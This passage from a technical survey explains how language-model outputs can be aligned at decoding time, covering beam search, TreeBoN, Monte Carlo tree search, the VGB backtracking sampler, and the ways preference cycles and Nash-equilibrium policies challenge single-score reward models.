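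PITA is less independent of a reward model than it may seem, because its formula for the soft value holds only under the Bradley–Terry model. Its training data also compare each completion with the same greedy completion. This gives only one win probability per completion, which isn't enough to detect a preference cycle among the completions themselves.

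## Tree search over partial answers

Guided decoding cannot revise a token after drawing it, so if an early score was wrong, the rest of the answer has to continue from the mistake. Tree search keeps several partial answers, extends them, and compares them again before deciding which to continue.

The tree has the prompt at its root. Each node is a partial answer, and its children extend it by a token or a block of text. Beam search and TreeBoN permanently discard weak nodes, while Monte Carlo tree search keeps them and can return to them. A more recent method, the backtracking sampler, follows a single partial answer but sometimes erases its latest token.

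### Beam search over blocks

*AIRL-S* (2025) sets out beam search as a short loop:

1. Draw N opening blocks from the language model.
2. Score each partial answer.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores.
4. Draw M continuations of each survivor and return to step 2, until the answers are complete.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the program keeps four openings and extends each in four ways, which gives 16 candidates again. An opening with the third-best score can therefore still lead to the final answer if its continuations score well. The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding is the special case where N equals M, so it keeps only one block each round.

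Beam search traditionally looks for the most probable text and ranks partial answers by the model's own probabilities. When used for alignment, it ranks them by a different score, and the quality of that score limits how well the method works.

### TreeBoN

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combines this loop with Best-of-N. With its standard settings and a limit of 384 tokens per answer, it generates 128 openings of 96 tokens, keeps the best 32 and continues each in four ways. It repeats this until the fourth layer, when it has 128 complete answers. An ordinary reward model then picks the final answer.

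The partial answers get their scores from a second language model, trained with DPO. If that model followed the tilted distribution exactly, the token rule of guided decoding would give

β × Σ log [π_DPO(token) / π_ref(token)] = V(s) − V(empty prefix)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the prefix s. The second term on the right is the same for all candidates, so the sum ranks them by soft value. Qiu and colleagues also divide each token's term by its position, which gives early tokens more weight. This adjustment made no measurable difference, with a win rate over Best-of-N of 62.1% with it and 61.5% without. Dividing by the reference probability was essential, since ranking by the DPO model's probability alone brought the win rate down to 22%.

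Best-of-128 and TreeBoN with 128 openings generate the same number of tokens. Qiu and colleagues therefore count their computation as equal, although TreeBoN scores both partial and finished answers and so costs somewhat more. With GPT-4 as the judge, TreeBoN won at least 60% of comparisons on most of the datasets, with a maximum of 65% on TutorEval, a set of questions about science textbooks. In a separate test on the general instructions of AlpacaFarm, they gave several methods about as many tokens as Best-of-16 uses:

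| Method | Win rate over Best-of-N, 192 tokens | Win rate over Best-of-N, 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative Rejection (early version, one round of pruning) | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| TreeBoN | 63.2% | 55.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the advantage at 384 tokens could be due to chance. The same is true of the most striking result, a 55% win rate for TreeBoN with eight openings over Best-of-128. But even a tie would be impressive, because TreeBoN used 6.3% as much computation as Best-of-128.

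TreeBoN's gain over Best-of-N depends on how it scores partial answers. The gain almost disappeared when an ordinary reward model scored them for pruning. Qiu and colleagues found that such a model's score for the first third of an answer correlated only weakly with its score for the whole answer, even when the text stopped at a natural break. This conflicts with the assumption behind Cascade Reward Sampling, whose developers worked with shorter answers.

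An operator who has a DPO model could also generate answers from it directly. Qiu and colleagues tested TreeBoN against one way of doing this, a beam search for the DPO model's most probable text, and TreeBoN won 55% to 58% of comparisons. Beam search is a weak baseline because a model's most probable answer is often not its best. Best-of-N with samples from the DPO model would be a harder test.

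Pruning also allows more drift from the reference model. Best-of-128 can make an answer at most 128 times as likely as it was under that model. In TreeBoN, each branch can split into four in each of three rounds, so the limit is 128 × 4³ = 8,192. The 128 finished answers may descend from as few as two of the original openings. TreeBoN can therefore reach rarer answers with the same number of tokens, but it can also exploit errors in the scores more.

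### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't recover a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), first developed for games, keeps every node it has visited and updates its estimates as the search continues. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies MCTS to text under the name PPO-MCTS.

The method starts with a model already trained with PPO. This training also produces a value model, which predicts how much reward the policy will collect after a given prefix, minus penalties for drifting from the original model. Developers usually discard the value model after training. Unlike a reward model, it has been trained on partial answers, and on answers written by this particular policy.

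Before choosing a token, the program runs a number of simulations, often 50. Each has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current text, follow the child with the highest selection score until reaching a node that the program hasn't yet evaluated.
2. **Expansion.** Add the most probable next tokens as its children.
3. **Evaluation.** Ask the value model for the node's value, or use the actual reward if the answer is complete.
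4. **Backup.** Update the averages and visit counts of all nodes on the way back.

The selection score of token z after prefix s is

Q(s, z) + c × π(z | s) × √n(s) / (1 + n(s+z))

Here Q is the current estimate of the token's value, π is the probability the PPO policy gives it, n counts visits, and c sets how much to explore. The second term increases with the token's probability and shrinks as the token is visited more.

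In the backup, a token's Q becomes the average value of the node it leads to, plus any reward or penalty for the step itself. A node's average is the mean of its children's Q values, weighted by their visits. (PPO can also discount later rewards, which the example below ignores.)

Suppose the policy gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. The value model scores the current text at 0.5, so both tokens start with Q = 0.5. We set c to 1 and leave out the penalties.

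| Simulation | Selection score, Yes | Selection score, No | Node evaluated | Its value | Q afterwards, Yes and No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | "Yes" | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.92 | "No" | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.06 | "No" plus one token | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 |

In the third simulation, the program follows "No" and evaluates one of its children at 0.4. This is the only child with a visit, so the average at "No" becomes 0.4, replacing the value model's initial estimate of 0.8. "No" now has two visits and "Yes" has one, so the average at the root is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4)/3 = 0.33. For the fourth simulation, the selection scores are 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No", so the program returns to "Yes". After the last simulation, it picks a token according to the visit counts.

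The standard method starts Q at zero, but Liu and colleagues changed it to start at the parent's value. PPO's values can be in the tens. If the first token the program tries has a value of 20 and all others start at zero, the exploration term is too small to make the search try another token.

Liu and colleagues tested PPO-MCTS on making continuations positive or negative in tone, reducing toxicity, generating useful background knowledge, and holding helpful and harmless conversations. For positive tone, it raised the success rate from 52% to 87%. Best-of-50 reached only 51%, but this is weak evidence about Best-of-N. If about half of all samples succeed, 50 samples will nearly always include a success unless the rate varies enormously between prompts. The low score more likely came from using the value model to select among the samples.

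The gain on conversations from HH-RLHF was much smaller. The average reward rose from 1.718 to 1.753, and human judges gave PPO-MCTS a win rate five percentage points higher. Replacing the value model with the ordinary reward model lowered the average to 1.700, slightly below the result without search. Sampling each token by its value alone, without a tree, lowered it to 0.895. That method uses the policy's probabilities only to choose the candidate tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

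PPO-MCTS evaluates both the policy and the value model in every simulation. Liu and colleagues' simple estimate is that with 50 simulations per token, it takes 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, though reusing parts of the tree for the next token reduces this. That is a lot of extra computation for the small improvement in conversation quality.

### How small errors multiply

Even a good value model is slightly wrong at most prefixes, and in guided decoding these errors can accumulate. Write W(s) for exp(V(s)/β), the weight that the token rule gives to a prefix. With exact soft values, these weights cancel from one step to the next. With estimates, each step leaves behind the ratio

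estimated W(s) / average estimated W of the extensions of s

and the answer's probability is off by the product of all these ratios.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. The reference model writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The correct sampler therefore writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimated weight is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the program writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524.

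This makes an answer of 100 a's about 105 times too likely. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19 for answers of 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 tokens and 0.98 for 10,000.

In another of their examples, the estimate lags one token behind, so it reflects every token except the one under consideration. Every candidate then gets the same weight, and guided decoding has no effect. The estimate still shows whether the previous token was a good choice, though, and a program that can go back could use that information.

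Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't build up if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward, because the program then samples correctly from a slightly different tilted distribution. The unweighted log-ratio from a DPO model automatically meets this condition because the model's next-token probabilities add up to one, but a separately trained prefix scorer generally doesn't.

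### A sampler that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial answers. At a partial answer s, it assigns these weights to the possible moves:

- erase the last token: W(s)
- add token z: π_ref(z | s) × W(s+z)

Half the time, the program stays where it is so that the walk converges. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It can only add a token to the empty prefix and can only erase one from a finished answer.

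The running example shows how this corrects errors. Each reply has two tokens, and A and B again share the first, whose correct weight is 1.64. If the estimated weight is twice that, guided decoding picks the shared token too often, and C's probability falls from 0.53 to 0.36.

VGB also moves to the shared token too often. But once there, it goes back with probability 3.29/(3.29 + 1.64), or two thirds, instead of the usual half. In the long run these two effects cancel. The walk crosses each link in the tree equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to

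π_ref(s) × W(s)

where s is the longer of the two partial answers that the link connects. A finished answer has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which is the tilted distribution. Wrong estimates at unfinished answers change how long the walk takes, but not the relative frequency of the finished ones.

The main theorem assumes that every estimated weight is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct one and that finished answers are given their exact reward. For answers of H tokens, the walk then needs roughly H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the distribution of its finished answers as close as desired to the tilted distribution. The walk may end at an unfinished answer, so the program may have to repeat it about H times, for a total of about H³ steps. A modified version reduces this total to about H². For 100 tokens, H²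 is 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for guided decoding.

When estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker. With enough steps, VGB still gives typical answers from the tilted distribution a reasonable share of its output probability. Neither result protects against a bad reward model, because VGB gives too much probability to finished answers that the model overrates.

The experiments mostly use small tasks where Rohatgi and colleagues could measure how close the output came to the target:

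- In the a, b, c task with trained estimates, VGB was closer to the correct distribution than guided decoding, and its advantage grew with length.
- In a task of completing balanced brackets, no setting of blockwise Best-of-N or blockwise rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity, with about the same number of calls to the language model.
- A 500-million-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better (an error of 70, against 92 for guided decoding), and the two methods were about equal in variety and in the types of objects used.
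- When the same model had to write sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini found VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

The program in these experiments stopped at the first finished answer, which saves time but loses the guarantee. In the example with the doubled estimate, stopping there gives C a probability of 0.46, between guided decoding's 0.36 and the correct 0.53. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvements required extra computation. They also tested requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't, so it is not yet known how useful VGB is for human preferences.

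### Highest score or tilted distribution

Beam search, TreeBoN and MCTS search for a high-scoring answer, while VGB is designed to sample each answer with its target probability. Only the sampling approach has a β that sets how far the output should drift from the original model, however long the program runs. With the other methods, more computation usually increases the drift and can lead to over-optimisation if the reward model is flawed.

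Maximising isn't always the better way to get a high reward, either. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, an answer has 20 tokens here, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten tokens are all 0. It earns 1/512 if it starts with 1, and all other answers earn nothing. The average reward is 1/1,024 after an initial 0 and 1/512 after an initial 1.

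A program that always follows the higher average starts its answer with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. Beam search has the same problem with any beam of up to 512 partial answers, because those starting with 1 fill the beam. A sampler that weights answers by their reward starts with 0 a third of the time. Using the averages from there leads it to a reward of 1, so its average reward is at least 1/3.

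Beam search would succeed here if it scored each prefix by its best possible completion. But that value is hard to learn, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that MCTS back up the maximum when a test can confirm success, as with code, and the average when scores are noisy. Preference scores are noisy, so the second recommendation applies to them.

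### When search beats Best-of-N

Most comparisons between search and Best-of-N use mathematics, where right answers are easy to check. They typically score each step with a process reward model, a network trained to judge partial solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) finds that no tree search method beat Best-of-N, although the searches generated considerably more tokens. The process reward model became less reliable later in a solution. Methods that relied on its scores at every step did worst, and the version of MCTS that used only scores for finished solutions had the best average rank among the searches.

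*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) compares best-of-N with step-by-step search on the MATH-500 problems, using a small Phi-3.5 model and an equal budget of 64 candidates. Best-of-N solved 65.8% of the problems and step-by-step search solved 66.4%. Adding a penalty that made the search's scores harder to over-optimise raised this to 70.2% with almost no extra running time, a larger gain than the one from switching to tree search.

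TreeBoN's results on grade-school mathematics were similar. With a process reward model and a limit of 192 tokens, it solved 51.0% of problems, compared with 43.7% for Best-of-128. At 384 tokens, enough to complete most solutions, TreeBoN solved 95.7% and Best-of-128 solved 97.3%. Search helped when the token limit would otherwise have cut off many answers, but made no clear difference once Best-of-N could finish them.

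The choice of search method matters when tokens are scarce. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compares beam search with a version of MCTS that accounts for the remaining token budget, on the hardest MATH-500 problems. With 10,000 tokens per problem, MCTS solved 66% and beam search 33%. With 30,000 tokens, the gap narrowed, with MCTS solving 71% and beam search 60%. The beam search figures come from a single run with one setting.

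MCTS can take longer than beam search even when it generates fewer tokens, because each MCTS simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, while beam search can extend all its candidates at once. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes MCTS as less practical than beam search for services where users are waiting, because of its repeated simulations.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that search works best where the finished answer can be checked reliably, and typically adds little over strong decoding methods in open-ended writing. TreeBoN is the main contrary evidence here, since its win rates were measured on open-ended instructions with roughly equal computation. But it needed a DPO model to score partial answers, and with an ordinary reward model it was hardly better than Best-of-N. An operator who has only an ordinary reward model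 should therefore probably use the tokens to generate complete answers.

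## What a single score cannot represent

Best-of-N, rejection sampling, guided decoding and tree search all start from a single score for each answer. General preference models do not assume, as Bradley–Terry does, that such scores determine every comparison. They specify only a preference function P(y ≻ y'), with the condition that P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. These preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and one score per answer cannot reproduce such a cycle.

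### How consistent people produce a cycle

A group can prefer in a circle even if none of its members does. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which three people privately score three replies, here named X, Y and Z:

| Reply | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

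Each person has a clear ranking, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. If a large population splits evenly between the same three rankings, each of these majorities is still two thirds, so asking more people doesn't break the cycle.

All three replies have the same average score, so ranking them by score gives a tie. Comparisons produce a cycle because they record which reply a person prefers but not by how much.

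### When a matching reward exists

A weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry formula is that the reward match only the direction of each majority, not its size. That is, r(y) must be greater than r(y') whenever P(y ≻ y') is above 1/2. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair of answers is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no preference cycle.

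If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, no reward r can score every winner above the loser, because r(X) would have to be greater than itself. If there are no cycles, we can construct such a reward. We start at any answer and keep moving to one that beats the current one. This walk never returns to an earlier answer, so with finitely many answers it must end at one that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower reward each time.

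Checking every group of three answers is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats W and W beats X. If Z beats X, then X, Y and Z form a cycle of three. If X beats Z instead, then X, Z and W do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Liu, Long and colleagues also study how likely cycles are. They assume that at least three labellers each rank all n answers, without ties and independently of one another. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. The more general version, the Luce model, gives each answer a weight between two fixed positive limits. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the remaining answers in the same way, until all are ranked. Under either version, the probability that the majority preferences contain no cycle shrinks exponentially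 as n grows.

If there are three labellers and all rankings are equally likely, any three given answers form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6% of the time. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance that no group is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 0.56. With 300 answers and a hundred groups, that chance falls to 0.003. The limits on the weights keep each group's chance of a cycle from approaching zero. Without them, each answer's weight could be a million times the next one's, and nearly everyone would give the same ranking.

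The theorem shows that no reward is likely to match every majority of a small panel over a large set of answers, but it does not show that people's underlying preferences are cyclic. In the Luce model, a labeller ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the answers' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward, so the population from which the labellers come has no cycle. Cycles appear in a finite panel because its majorities can differ from the population's when preferences are close. For any fixed set of answers with different weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly have no cycles. A population divided like the three people in the table is a stronger objection to reward models, but how often real preferences are divided this way is an empirical question.

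A cycle also doesn't have to affect the best answer. Three answers may beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats all of them. A program could return this fourth answer, which is called a Condorcet winner because it wins every pairwise comparison. But Liu, Long and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, Condorcet winners also become rare. With three labellers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

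### Preferences without cycles can still violate Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry formula constrains the sizes of majorities as well as their directions. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of a preference, log[P/(1 − P)], which the formula sets equal to r(y) − r(y'). Log-odds must therefore add up along a chain of comparisons. If X beats Y with probability 0.6 and Y beats Z with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 each time, so X must beat Z with odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. If the actual probability is 0.55 or 0.95, the preferences contain no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits all three probabilities.

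Such a misfit can lead to the wrong choice. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two labellers rank X above Y above Z, and three rank Z above X above Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these votes is highest for X, because X's unanimous win over Y outweighs its narrow loss to Z.

### One cycle with changing winners

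The three replies A, B and C from the earlier sections can show how a preference cycle affects each method. The reference model still generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but pairwise preferences now replace the rewards. A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7.

Judges who each rank the replies consistently could not produce these numbers. A consistent judge agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities could add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.2. At least one judge in five must therefore agree with all three, which makes their own preferences circular. Inconsistent people, or a language model acting as judge, might produce a general preference function like this one.

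Averaging is a natural way to turn these preferences into scores. A reply's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other replies. One can also weight the average by the probability that an opponent gives each reply, counting a reply against itself as 1/2. The last two columns of the table show these weighted averages for two opponents that mix A, B and C in different proportions.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Against the mix 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Against the mix 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
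|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A has the highest Borda score, although 70% of judges prefer C to A. A also does best against the reference model's mix of replies. If the reference model writes A slightly more often and B slightly less often, C does best instead, even though the judges' preferences stay the same.

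B has the lowest score in all three columns, but discarding it can still affect the choice between A and C. A's average is high because A easily beats B. Without B, only the comparison between A and C remains, and C wins it.

### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

A developer who trains an ordinary reward model on such preferences still gets a score for every answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these scores rank the answers in the same order as Borda scores do. The theorem assumes that labellers compare uniformly random pairs, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

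The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, each answer's average predicted win probability must equal its average actual win probability. The prediction for y against y' is σ(r(y) − r(y')), which rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher actual average must have a higher reward. For A, B and C, the fitted rewards are about 0.14, −0.55 and 0, and they give these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual probability | Reward model's prediction |
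|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| C over A | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The averages all match, but the reward model's prediction is 0.23 too low at every step of the cycle, and it predicts the wrong majority preference for two of the three pairs. A randomly chosen judge would agree with its pick only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also saw this in practice, where Bradley–Terry reward models did about as well as random guessing on cyclic preferences.

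In practice, the pairs usually come from a language model, which writes some answers more often than others. Munos and colleagues prove that the learned reward matches each answer's average win rate against answers drawn from that model. So a reward model trained on pairs from the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 mix scores A highest, and one trained on pairs from the 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 mix scores C highest. They also prove that whenever no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the learned reward depends on which model wrote the training answers. A preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that one beats the other, avoids this dependence in the ideal case, but with limited data it will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

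Siththaranjan and colleagues describe disagreement between labellers as one case of "hidden context", anything that affects a judgement but doesn't appear in the reward model's input. In one of their simulations, each answer has a number between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an answer above 0.8 is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. The answers above 0.8 have the highest average value, but their Borda scores are middling because half the people put them last. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone.

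They found a more practical effect in HH-RLHF, where some labels compare helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The models preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time when trained only on the harmlessness labels, 52.4% when trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 25.1% when trained on both. Any way of averaging the two goals could give a figure in between, so this result isn't specific evidence for Borda scores, but it shows that a single score can hide a disagreement that matters for safety.

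Representing a preference cycle takes more than one number per answer, but two can be enough. Zhang and colleagues give each answer a list of numbers and compute the log-odds of a preference from two such lists. In the simplest case, the lists are pairs, (u, v) and (u', v'), and the log-odds are u × v' − v × u'. The pairs (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C reproduce all three probabilities. If every answer has the same v, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With enough numbers per answer, the method can represent any preference function over a finite set of answers, and its trained version was nearly perfect on cyclic data. But it only describes preferences, so a program still needs a rule for choosing which answer to return.

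### What each method needs

Hosseini and colleagues observe that existing decoding-time methods based on search or rejection sampling don't handle general preferences. The example shows where each method fails, even when the program is given every preference exactly.

Best-of-N requires a ranking of the replies it draws. If they include A, B and C, each of these loses to one of the others, so there is no best reply to return. If the program compares the three one at a time and keeps the winner each time, the last reply it looks at always wins, whatever the order. Choosing by Borda score among the replies drawn avoids this, but then the program picks A from A, B and C and picks C from A and C, so its choice between A and C depends on whether it also drew B. The usual win rate of N/(N+1) over the reference model no longer follows either, because its derivation assumes that one of N + 1 replies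 scores highest.

In rejection sampling, the acceptance probability must depend on the drawn answer alone. The preferences don't give A such a probability, because A wins 90% of the time against B but only 30% of the time against C. The program could compare each draw with a fresh answer from the reference model and accept the draw if the judge prefers it. It would then output A, B and C with probabilities of 0.58, 0.19 and 0.23. But C wins 60% of the time against that output and A only 53%, so a program meant to do well against its own answers should now accept C more readily than A. Its acceptance probabilities would have to change whenever its output changed.

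Guided decoding scores a prefix by averaging such weights over its completions, so it has the same problem one step earlier. As before, A and B share their first token and C starts with another. After the shared token, the reference model continues to A with probability 0.625 and to B with probability 0.375. This prefix wins 75% of the time against an opponent that always answers B, while C's first token wins 40%. If the opponent always answers C instead, the prefix wins only 41% of the time and C's first token wins 50%. The best continuation of the prefix also changes, from A against the first opponent to B against the second. A prefix scorer trained against one opponent would therefore favor the wrong tokens against the other.

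Tree search requires a branch's value to stay the same when the program prunes other branches. Average win probability over the remaining candidates doesn't meet this requirement. A program that ranks branches this way returns A if it immediately keeps only the best of the three replies, but C if it first drops B, the weakest, and then compares the other two. The beam width therefore determines the answer even though every comparison is exact. Monte Carlo tree search avoids pruning, but its stored averages would mix the results of comparisons with candidates from different stages of the search.

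### A fixed opponent restores the score

All four methods work again if the opponent stays the same. Let μ be a fixed policy. Then

s(y) = P(y ≻ μ) = average of P(y ≻ y'), with y' drawn from μ

is a single number for each answer. It gives Best-of-N an order, and exp(s(y)/β) gives rejection sampling a weight that depends on y alone. Guided decoding can average these weights over a prefix's completions, and pruning a branch doesn't change anyone's score. A program can estimate s(y) by comparing y with a sample of answers from μ.

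Azar and colleagues proposed training a model on this score in 2023. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives their general objective:

maximise over π:  E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from μ

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, and the objective has the same solution as DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the win rate against μ minus the KL penalty, and it needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. The choice of Ψ matters most for one-sided comparisons. For example, raising a win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to the win rate but 2.4 to the log-odds.

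Even when a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences perfectly, a policy with a higher average reward can lose to one with a lower average more often than it wins. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that returns the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average reward of 0.73. A policy that always returns the third answer has an average reward of only 0.69, but it beats the first policy 50.5% of the time.

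A policy optimized against a fixed opponent is only good against that opponent. With the reference model as μ, the scores of A, B and C are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.57. Always answering A gives the highest win rate, 58%, but loses to C 70% of the time. Such a policy is fine if the operator cares about one comparison, such as improving on the current model or beating a named competitor on a leaderboard. But its win rate is a poor basis for claiming that people prefer its answers in general.

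### When the opponent is the policy itself

One can avoid choosing an opponent by looking for a policy that does well against every opponent. Munos and colleagues treat this as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when the judge prefers its answer. A Nash policy is a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats more than half the time. At least one exists for any finite set of answers. In the example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and each answer then wins exactly half the time against it. A has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability, because C, which beats A, appears so often.

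Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when no two answers are tied, a Nash policy always returns the same answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it must randomize among several answers.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out that a learned preference model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on. As with rewards, each player is therefore penalised by β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which keeps it near that model. Munos and colleagues prove that this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π\*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as what economists call a quantal response equilibrium.

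The formula for π\* follows from the result about tilted distributions. At the equilibrium, π\* must be the best reply to itself. Hold the opponent fixed at π\*, and each answer has the score P(y ≻ π\*). The policy that maximises this score minus β times the KL divergence is the reference model tilted by it:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/β)

This has the same form as the earlier formula, with a win probability in place of the reward, but π\* appears on both sides, so each answer's weight depends on the unknown policy. If π\* were known, the win probabilities against it would be ordinary scores, and rejection sampling or guided decoding could use them to sample from π\*.

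At β = 0.1, the equilibrium in the example chooses A with probability 0.39, B with 0.13 and C with 0.48. The table compares it with other policies. The last column shows how often each policy loses to the single reply that beats it most often.

| Policy | A, B, C | Win rate over the reference model | Strongest reply against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | A, 0.58 |
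| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | C, 0.70 |
| Tilted by win probability over the reference model, β = 0.1 | 0.71, 0.03, 0.26 | 0.57 | C, 0.64 |
| Penalised equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 0.39, 0.13, 0.48 | 0.54 | C, 0.57 |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.50 | all tied, 0.50 |

C still beats the penalised equilibrium 57% of the time. This is consistent with the definition, because an opponent that always answers C incurs a drift penalty of 0.16, which outweighs its extra wins. Without a penalty, no reply beats the Nash policy more than half the time, but the Nash policy doesn't beat the reference model either. An operator who wants a visible improvement over the current model might reasonably prefer the policy optimised to beat that model.

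Munos and colleagues favour the equilibrium partly because it preserves differences of opinion. They imagine three types of people who each care about only one of the three comparisons between three replies. When the types are almost equally common, a tiny shift in their numbers can change which reply has the highest reward, while the Nash policy still gives each reply a probability close to one third. But this example compares the Nash policy with one that always picks the highest-reward reply. A tilted distribution with a reasonable β would also keep all three replies and change smoothly.

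Repeatedly substituting the latest guess for π\* into the right-hand side of the formula doesn't reliably find the equilibrium. In the example at β = 0.1, starting from the reference model, the probability of A goes from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.54, and the policy keeps cycling. When A is common, C gains weight, which then favors B, which in turn favors A again. With a larger β, the tilt is weaker and the process can settle. Finding the equilibrium reliably therefore requires solving for the policy and its weights together, as Best-of-Nash does for a set of sampled answers.

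## How often preferences run in cycles

The cycle among replies A, B and C is an invented example, so it isn't evidence of how common cycles are. Measured rates depend heavily on whether a study counts cyclic groups of three answers, prompts with at least one cycle, or all the answers that belong to a cycle. They also depend on whether the preferences come from one person, a group, or a language model acting as judge.

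### Cycles that chance alone produces

The preference function P(y ≻ y') is how often a judge would prefer y to y' over many repetitions, but most studies collect only one or a few verdicts per pair. Single verdicts can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities contain none.

A judge who compares three answers in pairs and flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly also produces cycles. With one verdict per pair, answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 form a cycle 12.7% of the time, and answers with scores of 4, 2 and 0 form one 2.8% of the time. Finding cycles in a few percent of triples therefore doesn't by itself show that one score per answer is inadequate.

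Rates of intransitivity look higher when ties are possible. If A beats B and B beats C, a tie between A and C also violates transitivity, the rule that preferences must fit a ranking. Of the 27 possible combinations of wins, losses and ties among three answers, 14 break this rule, so random verdicts would violate it 52% of the time.

### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges

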